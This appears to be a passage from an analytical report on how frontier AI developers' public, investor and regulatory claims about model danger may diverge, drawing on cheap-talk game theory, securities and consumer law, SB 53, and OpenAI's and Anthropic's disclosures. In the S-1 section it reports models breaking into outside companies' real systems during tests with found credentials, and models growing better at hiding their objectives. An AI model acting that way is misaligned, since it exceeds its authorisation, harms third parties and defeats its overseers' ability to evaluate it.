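A low score means the researchers found too little public evidence, so the company may still have kept its promise. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, and a company has good reason not to publish details of its security. High scores can also be misleading. Companies that made no audio or image models got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with child safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

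The scoring also required judgement. Two researchers scored the answers independently and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 76%. The team then settled the rest. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague commitments, such as a promise to work on "advancing privacy".

The scores are not evidence that the White House commitments changed companies' behaviour, because nobody scored the same companies before they signed. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group scored higher because its business practices fitted the commitments better. To estimate the effect of signing, a researcher would need scores from 2022 and a group of similar companies that never signed.

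A precise promise is easier to check than a vague one. In August 2025 xAI published a framework that ruled out releasing a model if it lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Gallagher reports that the company released Grok Code Fast 1 a week later, with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding.

In June 2026 xAI replaced the numerical limit with a general rule for deciding whether each "systemic risk" is acceptable. That term comes from EU law, so lawyers may have rewritten the passage to match European rules. xAI may also have wanted to drop a limit that one of its models had exceeded. Zhu found no published explanation of the change, and the timing fits both possibilities.

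## Incentives to say different things to different audiences

A frontier developer's income depends on what several groups believe about its models, and each group can help or harm the developer in a different way. The table lists, for each group, the belief that would help the developer most, whether or not it is true.

| Listener | What the listener can do | Belief that would help the developer |
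|---|---|---|
| Regulators and lawmakers | Restrict a model or make it costly to sell | The model is under control, or the country cannot afford to hold it back |
| Customers | Buy access | The model is powerful, and safe enough to use at work |
| Investors | Supply money | The model is powerful, and no regulator will stop its sale |
| Rivals | Compete, copy or give up | Catching up would cost too much |
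| Staff and recruits | Join, stay, resign or speak out | The company behaves responsibly |
| The public | Vote, protest or stop using the product | The company behaves responsibly, and AI will do more good than harm |

In the short run, an official's belief about a model can matter more than anyone else's, because an official who thinks the model is dangerous may stop all sales, while a customer who thinks it is weak just buys a different one. The June 2026 export order covered only foreign nationals, but it led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer, as DiMolfetta reports in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (2026).

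*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes AI companies asking for lighter regulation in return for voluntary cooperation, and tying the request to rivalry between countries. A company that argues this way can tell officials that AI is dangerous and still oppose restrictions, because it can present the danger as a reason to develop the technology before an adversary does.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing firms, which build products on it. Customers pay for safety as well as power, but the supplier may not receive the full value of its safety investment, so it may invest less than would maximise the whole industry's profit. This could tempt the supplier to talk about safety instead of investing in it, though that is an inference, because the model covers investment and not claims.

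A developer's incentives conflict most sharply over how dangerous to say its models are. If customers and investors take danger as a sign of power, calling a model dangerous raises sales, but it is also the claim most likely to lead to restrictions.

### A game with two listeners

Economists call a statement cheap talk if it costs nothing to make, binds nobody and cannot be checked. Cheap talk can still inform people when speaker and listener want similar things. A 1982 model by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, summarised in *The Confidence Game* (2026), shows that talk becomes less informative as the speaker's and listener's interests diverge, until the listener learns nothing from it.

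Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, studied a speaker who faces two listeners who can each act on what they hear. One of their examples is a company that wants bond-rating agencies to think it is rich and its trade union to think it is poor. Neither listener should believe what the company says in private, since it would say the same whatever its finances. But if it has to make one statement to both, its incentives to overstate and understate its wealth may cancel out.

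The same reasoning applies to a developer with a new model. Suppose that the model is either powerful and dangerous or ordinary and safe, and that only the developer knows which. The numbers are invented:

- If the market thinks the model is dangerous, the developer earns 4.
- If the regulator thinks so, it restricts the model. This costs the developer 3 if the model really is dangerous, because the developer would have limited its release anyway, and 6 if it is safe.
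- If both listeners think the model is safe, the developer gains and loses nothing.

In private, both kinds of developer tell the market that the model is powerful, since this earns 4 either way, and tell the regulator that it is safe, since this avoids a loss of 3 or 6. The market and the regulator therefore learn nothing and keep their earlier beliefs.

In public, the developer must choose one statement for both.

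| True state of the model | Developer says "dangerous" | Developer says "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 4 − 3 = +1 | 0 |
| Safe | 4 − 6 = −2 | 0 |

A developer does better by telling the truth about whether its model is dangerous or safe, so both listeners can believe what it says. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline.

Under their general condition, public honesty is possible if the speaker's gains and losses from telling the truth instead of lying, added across all listeners, total zero or more in each state. With a dangerous model, telling the truth gains the speaker 4 from the market and loses 3 with the regulator, a total of +1. With a safe model, it loses 4 with the market and saves 6 with the regulator, a total of +2.

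### When public statements stop being credible

The result depends on the restriction costing the developer of a safe model more than the developer of a dangerous one. If it costs 3 either way, every developer gains 1 by calling its model dangerous. If it costs 6 either way, every developer would lose 2 by doing so, so they all call their models safe. In general, developers are honest only if the restriction costs at most 4 for a dangerous model and at least 4 for a safe one.

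Restricting a dangerous model plausibly does sometimes cost its developer less than restricting a safe one. Anthropic had chosen to offer Mythos Preview only to selected partners, so an official limit on access would have cost it relatively little. A similar limit on Fable 5, which was on general sale, stopped a much larger business. But a dangerous model might also have the most customers to lose. If a restriction cost the developer of a dangerous model 6 and the developer of a safe one 3, each developer would gain by pretending to be the other, and nobody could believe either of them.

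A regulator could accidentally give developers a reason to exaggerate danger. If it tested restricted models and quickly released the safe ones, a false claim of danger would cost only 1, and a developer with a safe model could gain 3 by making one. The regulator could prevent this by publishing its test results, because the market would learn that the model was ordinary.

The developer may also prefer to be vague. Suppose half of all new models are dangerous. Customers will pay for a model if they think it is more than 30% likely to be powerful, while the regulator will restrict it only if it thinks the model is more than 70% likely to be dangerous. A developer that reveals nothing leaves both estimates at 50%, so it avoids the restriction and earns 4, compared with 1 or 0 if it were honest. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a boss who won't say which of two employees will be promoted,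 because both will stay as long as neither knows. The same motive could explain some of the companies' vaguer writing about safety, although a vague sentence may only mean that the company hasn't made up its mind.

The game allows only "dangerous" and "safe", but a developer can also announce publicly that its underlying model is powerful and its deployed service is safe. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-5.6 Sol made both claims. If the market responds to the first claim and the regulator accepts the second, the developer benefits from both without hiding anything. Publication would not force the developer to choose between them, and the regulator would have to find out whether the safeguards work.

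### When privacy helps

Publishing everything could also silence a developer that would have been honest in private. Suppose a developer finds a flaw in its safeguards. Telling officials is worth 2 to it, because they help fix the flaw, but telling customers would cost it 5 in lost sales. It would disclose the flaw in a confidential report, but disclosing it publicly would leave it 3 worse off, so it would keep quiet. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion and compare it with diplomacy, where negotiators who had to say everything in public might say nothing of substance.

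In their simple model, a speaker with reason to be honest with each listener separately will also be honest with both together. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, showed that this is guaranteed only when there are two possible states. With three, private talk can inform the listeners in some cases where nothing said in public is credible. *Going Public* (2026) models a project that needs a collective decision. In that model, by contrast, the person promoting the project can achieve with public messages anything that private ones would achieve. Private messages are more flexible but less credible.

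These results support AI developers publishing general descriptions of a model's dangers, since investors and officials would otherwise hear different versions. They give less support to publishing every report of a specific flaw.

People in a laboratory behave roughly as the two-listener model predicts. In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov (2010) had 48 Princeton students play versions of the game for money, with one or two listeners. The theory correctly predicted whether and how adding the second listener would change speakers' truthfulness in all ten situations compared, and listeners' trust in eight of them.

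Listeners mistakenly focused on their own relationship with the speaker and partly ignored the other listener, though they improved with practice. A regulator who made the same mistake would judge a public claim as if the developer had written it only for officials, and would overlook its value to investors. The experiment does not show how common this mistake is among professionals. The students also changed partners every round, so they had no reputation to protect.

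### Firms that attract political attention

Accounting research suggests a simpler reason to sound reassuring. Large profits can attract taxes, regulation and hostile politicians, so a prominent company may prefer to report smaller ones. *Towards a Positive Theory of the Determination of Accounting Standards* (Watts and Zimmerman, 1978) included these "political costs" in a model to predict which companies would support a change in accounting rules.

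Watts and Zimmerman predicted that large firms would favour a new accounting standard if it reduced their reported earnings. All other firms would oppose it if the extra bookkeeping was expensive enough to make lobbying worthwhile. They tested this on companies' submissions about adjusting accounts for inflation, made to the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets American accounting rules. The submissions were consistent with the predictions, but they show only which rules companies argued for, and a company could have had other reasons for its view.

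If danger attracts political attention to AI developers as profit does to other firms, we would expect the most prominent developers to play danger down, especially when addressing officials or when scrutiny increases. Anthropic's statement on the night of the export order partly fits this prediction, because it left out the progress British government testers had made against Fable 5's safeguards. Its account of 30 June fits less well, because it still stressed how dangerous Mythos 5 could be.

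A company's wish to impress investors can also outweigh its wish to avoid official attention. Farrell and Gibbons mention a puzzle from the 1970s, when American companies could have cut their tax bills by switching to an accounting method called LIFO ("last in, first out"). LIFO values the goods a company sells at their most recent cost, which lowers reported profit when inflation is high. Many companies were reluctant to switch. One explanation is that investors saw the same profit figures as the tax authorities, and the companies wanted those figures to look large. The reported figure directly changed the tax bill, so this was not cheap talk, but it suggests that a company may accept a real cost to impress the market.

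### Rules that cost rivals more

A company may instead want officials to worry, if the resulting rules would hurt its competitors. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains why this can be a better strategy than cutting prices to drive competitors out. Price cuts lose money at once in the hope of profits later, whereas raising rivals' costs can be profitable immediately, even if no rival closes, because rivals with higher costs produce less and the price rises. For example, a compulsory product standard might shut out competitors while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

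A dominant firm is sure to gain from raising its rivals' costs if its price would rise by more than its average cost at its current output. Suppose a safety rule adds $1.00 to small developers' cost per batch of requests and $0.20 to the largest developer's, whose sales stay the same. If the market price rises by $0.60, the largest developer earns $0.40 more per batch. If the price rises by only $0.10, it earns $0.10 less. The price rises most when customers will not reduce their use much, so the strategy works poorly if they can easily go without.

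*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that technology companies that call for regulation often help write it in ways that entrench them. It quotes the economist George Stigler, who held that regulation is as a rule "designed and operated primarily for" the industry's benefit. It accepts that this does not make all regulation futile or malign. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that industry influence over a regulator need not be corrupt, and that large technology firms have often exploited existing rules instead of seeking new barriers.

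The theory predicts that a developer will stress dangers shared by all advanced models and support rules that it already meets. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 fits this prediction, since the law required it to change little. But the strongest duties in SB 53 apply only to large developers, and the cost threshold in the original RAISE Act would have exempted most start-ups. Such laws do little to hinder start-ups, although they could still burden a large rival that had done less on safety. A developer that wanted to hold back small competitors would probably oppose these exemptions, so its position on them is a useful test of that motive.

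The two theories can predict opposite statements to the same official. A company worried about political costs plays down the danger, while one hoping to burden its rivals exaggerates it. Anyone who picks a theory after hearing the statement can therefore explain either one. A fair test would first work out who would bear most of the cost of a proposed rule, then predict what each developer will say about it.

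### Large organisations without a plan

A company can also give different accounts of its models without anyone intending it to. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argue that organisations adopt the departments, policies and procedures that society expects of them, because these bring legitimacy and help them survive. Safety and pollution programmes are among their examples. The expected procedures often get in the way of the daily work, so organisations let the work diverge from the procedures and assume good faith instead of inspecting closely.

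On this account, a developer might publish a safety framework because officials and customers expect one, while its engineers keep working much as before. The policy staff who describe the framework to a senator could sincerely believe it governs the engineers' work.

Brunsson (1986), in *Organizing for Inconsistencies*, argues that organisations under conflicting demands benefit from inconsistency. Their talk can satisfy one group, their decisions another, and what they produce a third. In one Swedish city, leading politicians ranked a new school first among 44 investments before an election and promised to build it as soon as possible. A few weeks after the election, they ranked it next to last. The city left it out of the following year's budget and built a new town hall.

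The same politicians drew up both lists, so that example looks like ordinary electioneering. Brunsson's more useful point is that an organisation can be inconsistent even if nobody in it is. Different departments deal with different outsiders, and each can speak honestly from its own position. Brunsson studied local governments, which cannot choose whose demands they face, and notes that a company can sometimes find a market where the demands don't conflict. A frontier developer has little chance of finding one while it sells to businesses, answers to several governments and recruits researchers who worry about catastrophe.

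If departments explain the differences, conflicting statements should come from different people, and each person should say much the same thing to every audience. Google's leaders in 2025 roughly fit this pattern, since Sundar Pichai sounded much less worried about AI than Demis Hassabis did. Sam Altman's move from proposing licences to opposing prior approval does not fit, because one person took both positions.

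The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger and found another way that false reassurance can arise without anyone planning it. Engineers at the company that made the shuttle's boosters had advised against launching below 53°F because cold could damage the rubber seals. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and the shuttle took off at 36°F and broke apart 73 seconds later. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that Vaughan expected to find "amoral, calculating managers" but learned from the records that NASA had consistently followed its own procedures. The seals had had problems before, but the shuttle kept returning after each repair, so NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk.

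AHRQ PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a US health agency's summary of Vaughan's book, also stresses that knowledge stayed in separate parts of the organisation and people explained away unwelcome test results. A developer could likewise grow more confident after several releases without a disaster, even if its tests had not improved. Its spokespeople would then be repeating the company's mistaken view of its own safety.

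These theories make different predictions about which news outsiders miss. If knowledge is merely scattered, outsiders should miss good and bad news about equally often, whereas an organisation protecting its legitimacy should disclose less of the bad. Zhu interprets the uneven reporting of weakened promises in safety frameworks as support for the second theory, but does not infer intent and allows that the people who write the announcements may simply be promoting their new measures.

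### Reasons to keep the story straight

Farrell and Gibbons left reputation out of their model, but a developer that sells models for years has a reputation to lose. Suppose a misleading claim is worth 3 today, and being believed is worth 1 at every later launch. If the developer values each launch at 90% of the one before, its credibility is worth 9 today (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on), and it should not risk losing that for 3. If it values each launch at only 50% of the one before, its credibility is worth 1, and the misleading claim is worth making. A company that is short of money, or about to sell shares, may be closer to the second case.

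Reputation is a weaker incentive when companies share it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) warns that an AI equivalent of the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident could devastate the entire sector. A careless developer would bear only part of that loss, so each developer has too little reason to protect the industry's reputation. Rivals do have a reason to expose a company whose claims put them all at risk, but they would also gain by accusing it falsely.

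Private statements sometimes become public. OpenAI's 2022 paper to EU officials was released through a freedom of information request, and Altman's email about discouraging rivals came out in a lawsuit. In the game, a developer with a dangerous model gets a payoff of 1 by telling the truth in public, but it would get 4 if each listener believed a different private story. With a 10% chance of a leak, the penalty for exposure would have to exceed 30 to make the private stories worse for the developer than telling the truth. Leaks therefore deter a developer only if they are likely or very damaging.

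A leak can also affect later audiences. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) models messages between groups that may cooperate or fight. In the model, a leaked message becomes part of a public record that later listeners consult. Cooperation or distrust then sustains itself, depending on whether the record shows a success or a failure. Similarly, if a developer were caught telling different audiences different things, officials might doubt its next claim even if it was true.

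Employees see both the test results and the sales material, and those who joined because they worry about AI may object if the two don't match. Skilled researchers are hard to replace, so their objections matter to the company. But many employees also own shares and gain from a higher valuation. If the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon is right that many senior people express more fear in private than to the press, the employees who knew about the difference tolerated it.

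Officials who deal with a company repeatedly can punish it without proving that it lied. During the June dispute, a senior official told Fox Business that the way Anthropic addressed vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust. Anthropic has a reason to be candid with officials because it will need the Commerce Department's cooperation for later models. That reason does not apply to the public, so a developer could tell officials about a problem while still publishing reassuring launch posts.

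### From motive to conduct

A motive to mislead can guide an investigation, but it does not prove that anyone misled. Every developer would like officials to think that its service is safe, including those whose service is safe. Suppose sincere developers call their service safe 90% of the time, and insincere developers, who say whatever benefits them, do so 95% of the time. An outsider who initially thinks a developer is equally likely to be sincere or insincere should raise the probability that it is insincere to only about 51% after hearing it call its service safe.

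Admissions of flaws are more informative. Suppose that 60% of sincere developers that discovered a serious flaw would report it to officials unprompted, but only 10% of other developers would. An outsider who saw a 50% chance that a developer was not sincere should lower it to about 14% after such a report. A calculating developer might admit to a minor flaw to win trust for a more important claim, so an admission is good evidence of sincerity only if it could seriously hurt the developer.

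A calculating developer may still be telling the truth. In the public version of the game, both kinds of developer are honest only because honesty serves their interests, and listeners can rely on them without knowing anything about their character. A sincere developer can be wrong, as NASA was about the shuttle. To show that a company deliberately misled someone, a critic needs evidence of what it knew when it spoke, such as when Anthropic first saw the Fable 5 exploit code.

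## Claims made under legal penalty

A company has more reason to be accurate when investors or officials can punish it for a false statement than when it gives an interview, so statements made under penalty deserve more weight than claims that carry no penalty. But each law punishes particular errors, and a company's lawyers will concentrate on avoiding those.

US securities law mainly punishes companies for hiding bad news. People who buy shares in a public offering can sue under the Securities Act of 1933 if the company's filing misstated an important fact or left out one it had to disclose. They don't have to prove the company meant to deceive them. A company may have to cover their losses if it stays silent about a disaster that then happens, but it normally owes them nothing for warning of one that doesn't.

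A long list of risks in a company's filing may be self-protection, so a reader cannot tell from it how likely the company considers any one risk. Suppose a company sees a one-in-10,000 chance that omitting a certain disaster will cost it $1 billion in court. The omission has an expected cost of $100,000, and a lawyer can write a paragraph about the disaster for far less. The company will therefore list even a disaster that it thinks will almost certainly never happen.

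Consumer law punishes companies for telling buyers that a product is safer than it is. A launch post that overstates safety can lead to an investigation, but one that dwells on danger seldom does. Consumer law and securities law therefore both favour warnings, and do little to stop companies from exaggerating danger. The main exception is a warning that misstates what the product can do. In 2024, two investment firms paid a total of $400,000 to settle charges by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, that they had made false claims about their use of AI.

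### Anthropic's share prospectus

Anthropic published its S-1, which contains its share prospectus, on 26 October 2026. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, or 28%. SpaceX's filing had 38 pages out of more than 250. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted 69,800 words of risk factors in Anthropic's filing and 15,600 in Meta's 2012 filing. But Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, used 50,400 words, so a company can write a very long risk section even if its products pose no catastrophic risk.

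In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how Anthropic's lawyers would word the risk of human extinction. Anthropic's SEC filing later used a long conditional sentence, which ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes in full. Anthropic wrote that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns about "sufficiently advanced AI systems", which could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without appropriate safeguards, oversight and security.

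ABC News summarised this sentence as a warning about Anthropic's own models, but it is about a class of systems that may not exist yet. The sentence also reports other people's concerns without stating whether Anthropic shares them.

Anthropic was much more direct about weapons. It wrote that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could meaningfully help people trying to develop chemical, biological or other dangerous weapons. In May 2025 it had said only that it could not rule this out for Claude Opus 4. The two statements are seventeen months and several stronger models apart, so new evidence could explain the change. The sentence in the filing gives no baseline and does not specify whether the models showed these abilities with their safeguards on.

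Anthropic called its safeguards "incomplete" and wrote that they "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". The words "have been" matter legally. Facebook once warned investors that misuse of its users' data could harm its business, when the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already misused such data. A federal appeals court ruled in 2023 that investors could sue over a risk that Facebook had presented as hypothetical. The Supreme Court dismissed Facebook's appeal in 2024 without deciding the question. A careful lawyer would now insist that a company admit to what has already happened, and readers learn more from that admission than from another warning about what may happen.

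Mills reports that Anthropic also admitted in the filing that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to outside companies' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, the model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and opened a person's private information. Anthropic added that it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their tasks or tried to evade oversight.

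Anthropic also described the danger of recursive self-improvement, or using AI to build better AI. Its models write much of its code and do a growing share of its research, including safety research. The company warned that a misaligned model "could undermine that work" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The models have also become better at hiding their objectives, so Anthropic's ability to measure how well it has aligned them "may decline as a result". According to Ortutay, the company wrote that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models".

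| Subject | Prospectus, October 2026 | Anthropic or its staff elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Others have raised concerns about sufficiently advanced AI; no probability given | Dario Amodei, the chief executive: 10% to 25%; Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research: above 10% within a decade |
| Weapons | The most capable models have shown abilities that could help | May 2025: could not rule this out for one model; February 2026: could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low |
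| Safeguards | Incomplete; people have got past them | June 2026: "robust enough for a general release"; September 2026: among the strongest in the industry |
| Self-improving AI | Progress may outrun the ability to evaluate and safeguard models | September 2026: no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (Hubinger) |

The two statements in the safeguards row have mildly conflicting implications, though the row looks like the best evidence that Anthropic told investors one thing and the public another. The September claim comes from a company spokesperson answering a researcher who had just resigned, in City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Safeguards can be stronger than any rival's and still be incomplete, and Anthropic had also told the public in June that some jailbreaks would probably succeed. Still, a customer who read only the spokesperson's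 remark would have been more confident than an investor who read the filing.

Anthropic took much the same position on a slowdown in public and in its S-1 filing. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reported in June that the company's public support for a slowdown depended on other developers joining in. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the filing also made a slowdown depend on the whole industry.

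Anthropic listed its public statements about AI's dangers as a risk to investors, saying they "may be used against us in litigation" (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*).

Chakravorti, a business school dean, objects that the filing covers harms only if they might cost Anthropic money. It mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions workers losing their skills. SEC rules require companies to disclose risks to the investment, so Anthropic had little reason to include harms that fall entirely on others. An investigator should not treat the filing as a complete list of the harms the company thinks its models could cause.

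### Extreme or understated?

Mills calls these "the wildest IPO risk factors in history". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read the same filing and concluded that Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". In his view, the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats misaligned AI as an ordinary engineering problem, and tries to sound as much like a normal business as possible.

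Mills and Mowshowitz disagree partly because they compare Anthropic's filing with different things. Mills compares it with other companies' filings, and no other company in modern history has warned investors about the end of humanity. Mowshowitz is writing for people who already know Anthropic, and compares the filing with what they have heard from the company before.

Mowshowitz has the better case on extinction. Nolan reports that Amodei has put the probability of AI destroying humanity between 10% and 25%. An investor would surely want to know that the chief executive thinks this, yet the filing's warning attributes the concern to unnamed people and gives no number. But Anthropic was about as blunt with investors about weapons, safeguards and the break-ins as it had been with anyone.

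The State of AI, a little-known website, anticipated the problem in September, when it pointed out that Anthropic had been able to discuss existential risk for five years with few consequences, but would soon have to describe it in a document that its officers and directors had to sign. The filing's cautious wording could mean that the company was never as worried as its staff sounded, or equally that lawyers will not let a company print a probability that nobody can support with data. The filing does not contradict Amodei and Hubinger, because they were giving personal estimates and it had to state the whole company's position.

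An earlier version of the filing would help show whether official pressure affected the wording. Anthropic (2026) announced that it had sent the SEC a confidential draft on 1 June, eleven days before the export order on Fable 5. SEC staff expect companies to publish such drafts before they start pitching to investors. A researcher could then compare how Anthropic described its safeguards and its relations with the government before and after the order, to the same audience and under the same law. Anthropic released new models in between, which would explain some changes.

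The warnings did not stop people from buying. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion on 19 November in the largest share offering ever. Investors may have dismissed the risk section as a formality, or read it and decided that such a powerful technology was worth the gamble.

### The Center for AI Safety's statement

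The day before the offering, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026). Its signatories call Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuse it of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". They include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, founders of other AI companies, and people who want AI built as fast as possible. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November.

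Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, lists the centre's three charges:

- Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement while pitching it to investors as a core advantage.
- It dropped its commitment to pause on its own when it weakened its safety framework in February.
- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

The prospectus supports the charge about self-improvement. Mowshowitz reads recursive self-improvement as the core of Anthropic's business plan, and reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. But investors could find the danger and the plan in the same document, so Anthropic did not tell one audience that self-improving AI was dangerous and another that it was safe. The signatories' real objection is to Anthropic's conduct, because they think a company that believes its own warning should not be racing.

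The statement is right that Anthropic weakened its safety framework, but the claim that it did so "quietly" is only half fair. The company explained at length why it had dropped its promise to pause, but did not identify many smaller changes. Its lobbying record is mixed, since it sought to narrow SB 1047 and later endorsed SB 53.

Anthropic appears not to have answered the statement directly. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, quotes a spokesperson's reply to safety critics in general. The spokesperson said the company has tried to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a careful developer can succeed commercially. This reply defends the strategy of competing but does not address the charges about pausing or lobbying.

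The statement's headline claim, "not a safe AI company", would fail the test that critics apply to developers, because it specifies no hazard, baseline or strength and so no evidence could prove it false. It also carries little legal risk for the people who signed it, because it is an opinion about a matter of public debate.

### What the law requires

Several laws punish developers for misleading statements, but they cover different speakers and audiences.

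| Law | Who must comply | What it forbids | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it | $1 million per violation, only for developers with revenue above $500 million |
| RAISE Act, New York, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | False statements, and failure to make required reports | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
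| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the European Commission's requests | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Federal Trade Commission Act, US | Most companies that sell to the public | Claims or omissions likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them | Usually an order first; more than $50,000 for each violation of the order |
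| State consumer laws, US | Companies that sell to the state's residents | Deceptive sales practices | Varies; up to $40,000 per violation in Iowa |
| Securities Act, US | Companies that sell shares, with their directors and banks | Untrue or missing important facts in the filing | Investors' losses, up to the price of the offering |

SB 53 also forbids large developers from misleading anyone about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Only California's attorney general can bring a case. The law exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. If a company tests a model carefully and wrongly concludes that the risk is low, the exception should protect it. A company that sincerely believes its model is harmless but never tested it would struggle to show that the belief was reasonable, and leaving out a bad test result would make good faith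 hard to show.

As SB 53's ban is worded, a developer could breach it by knowingly exaggerating a catastrophic risk to impress customers, as well as by understating one. California has less reason to pursue a case of exaggeration, however.

The law also settles part of the argument about baselines. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information only if people can already get it in a similar form from "a source other than a foundation model" (a large general-purpose AI model). A developer accused of hiding a weapons risk could therefore argue that the information was already available in a library, but not that a rival's chatbot already provided it.

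New York's legislature originally barred large developers from "knowingly" making false or materially misleading statements about the documents the RAISE Act requires. That rule would not have covered a company that made such statements out of carelessness. The state later amended the act to follow California's law more closely.

The EU rule applies only when a company misleads the Commission, intentionally or through negligence, in reply to one of its requests. Exaggerating safeguards in a launch post would not breach the rule, but repeating the exaggeration in such a reply could.

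The size of the fines matters as much as the wording. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million, the largest fine for one violation of SB 53, in about eight minutes. If revenue held at that rate for a year, the company could face an EU fine of up to about $2 billion.

### Fact, opinion and sales talk

"Our filter blocked 99% of the attacks we tried" is a statement of fact that a court can check, while "We believe our safeguards are strong enough" is an opinion. "Building AI for everyone" is what lawyers call puffery, sales talk too vague for anyone to rely on.

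In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court explained how securities law treats opinions, after a company had said it believed its contracts were legal. An honest opinion is not a false statement just because it turns out to be wrong. But stating an opinion can still break the law if the speaker does not hold it, or if the statement misleads investors about the opinion's basis. A company that says "we believe the model is safe" implies that it has looked into the question, so the statement may mislead investors if the company ran no tests.

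The FTC treats opinions similarly. Under its 1983 policy on deception, it ignores obvious exaggeration that ordinary customers would not take seriously. The FTC also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it.

Anthropic's statements about Fable 5 fall into different categories. The statement that a new classifier blocked one technique in over 99% of cases is a factual claim. "Robust enough for a general release" is an opinion that implies serious testing, which Anthropic says it did. "Some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" is close to puffery, though a regulator could compare the industry's safeguards. A company cannot count on a judge to dismiss a bold phrase as sales talk. In the Tesla ruling, the judge treated a product name as a claim about what the car could do.

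### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

The most specific allegation under SB 53 concerns a commitment in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which the company published in May 2026 as the law requires. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the framework commits OpenAI to assessing each new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI would assign the model a tier from one to three for each kind of risk, and the tier would determine the precautions.

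In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times. OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, and the system cards for all three lacked the tiers. If a court found three violations and imposed the maximum penalty, OpenAI would pay $3 million.

OpenAI answered that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said it had tested the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach to serious risks, and that the newer framework describes how those practices fit particular legal requirements. On this view, testing under the older framework had already covered the required work.

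That defence is plausible for cyberattacks. OpenAI rated Astra "critical" in that category, the highest level in the older framework, so it does not appear to have hidden the danger. The defence is weaker for loss of control, because the Midas Project says that the Preparedness Framework contains no assessment of that risk. OpenAI could also argue that it assigned the tiers privately and had promised only to assign them, though it does not make this argument in the answer Forlini reports. Whether the argument could work depends on the exact wording of the promise.

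OpenAI's answer may itself carry some legal risk. SB 53 forbids large developers to mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks, and a claim to comply with SB 53 is partly a claim to follow the framework. If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI would need to show that it sincerely and reasonably believed it was complying.

### The FTC's inquiry

An FTC spokesperson confirmed to CBS News in October that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law, but declined to say more. The FTC has not accused either company of anything. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) notes that the government uses such demands to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit. According to Axios' source, the FTC also planned to send demands to other AI organisations.

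The marketing materials and incident records could show what each company knew when it made a claim. But an inquiry can end without a case, and the agency may never publish what it finds.

### Eight states against OpenAI

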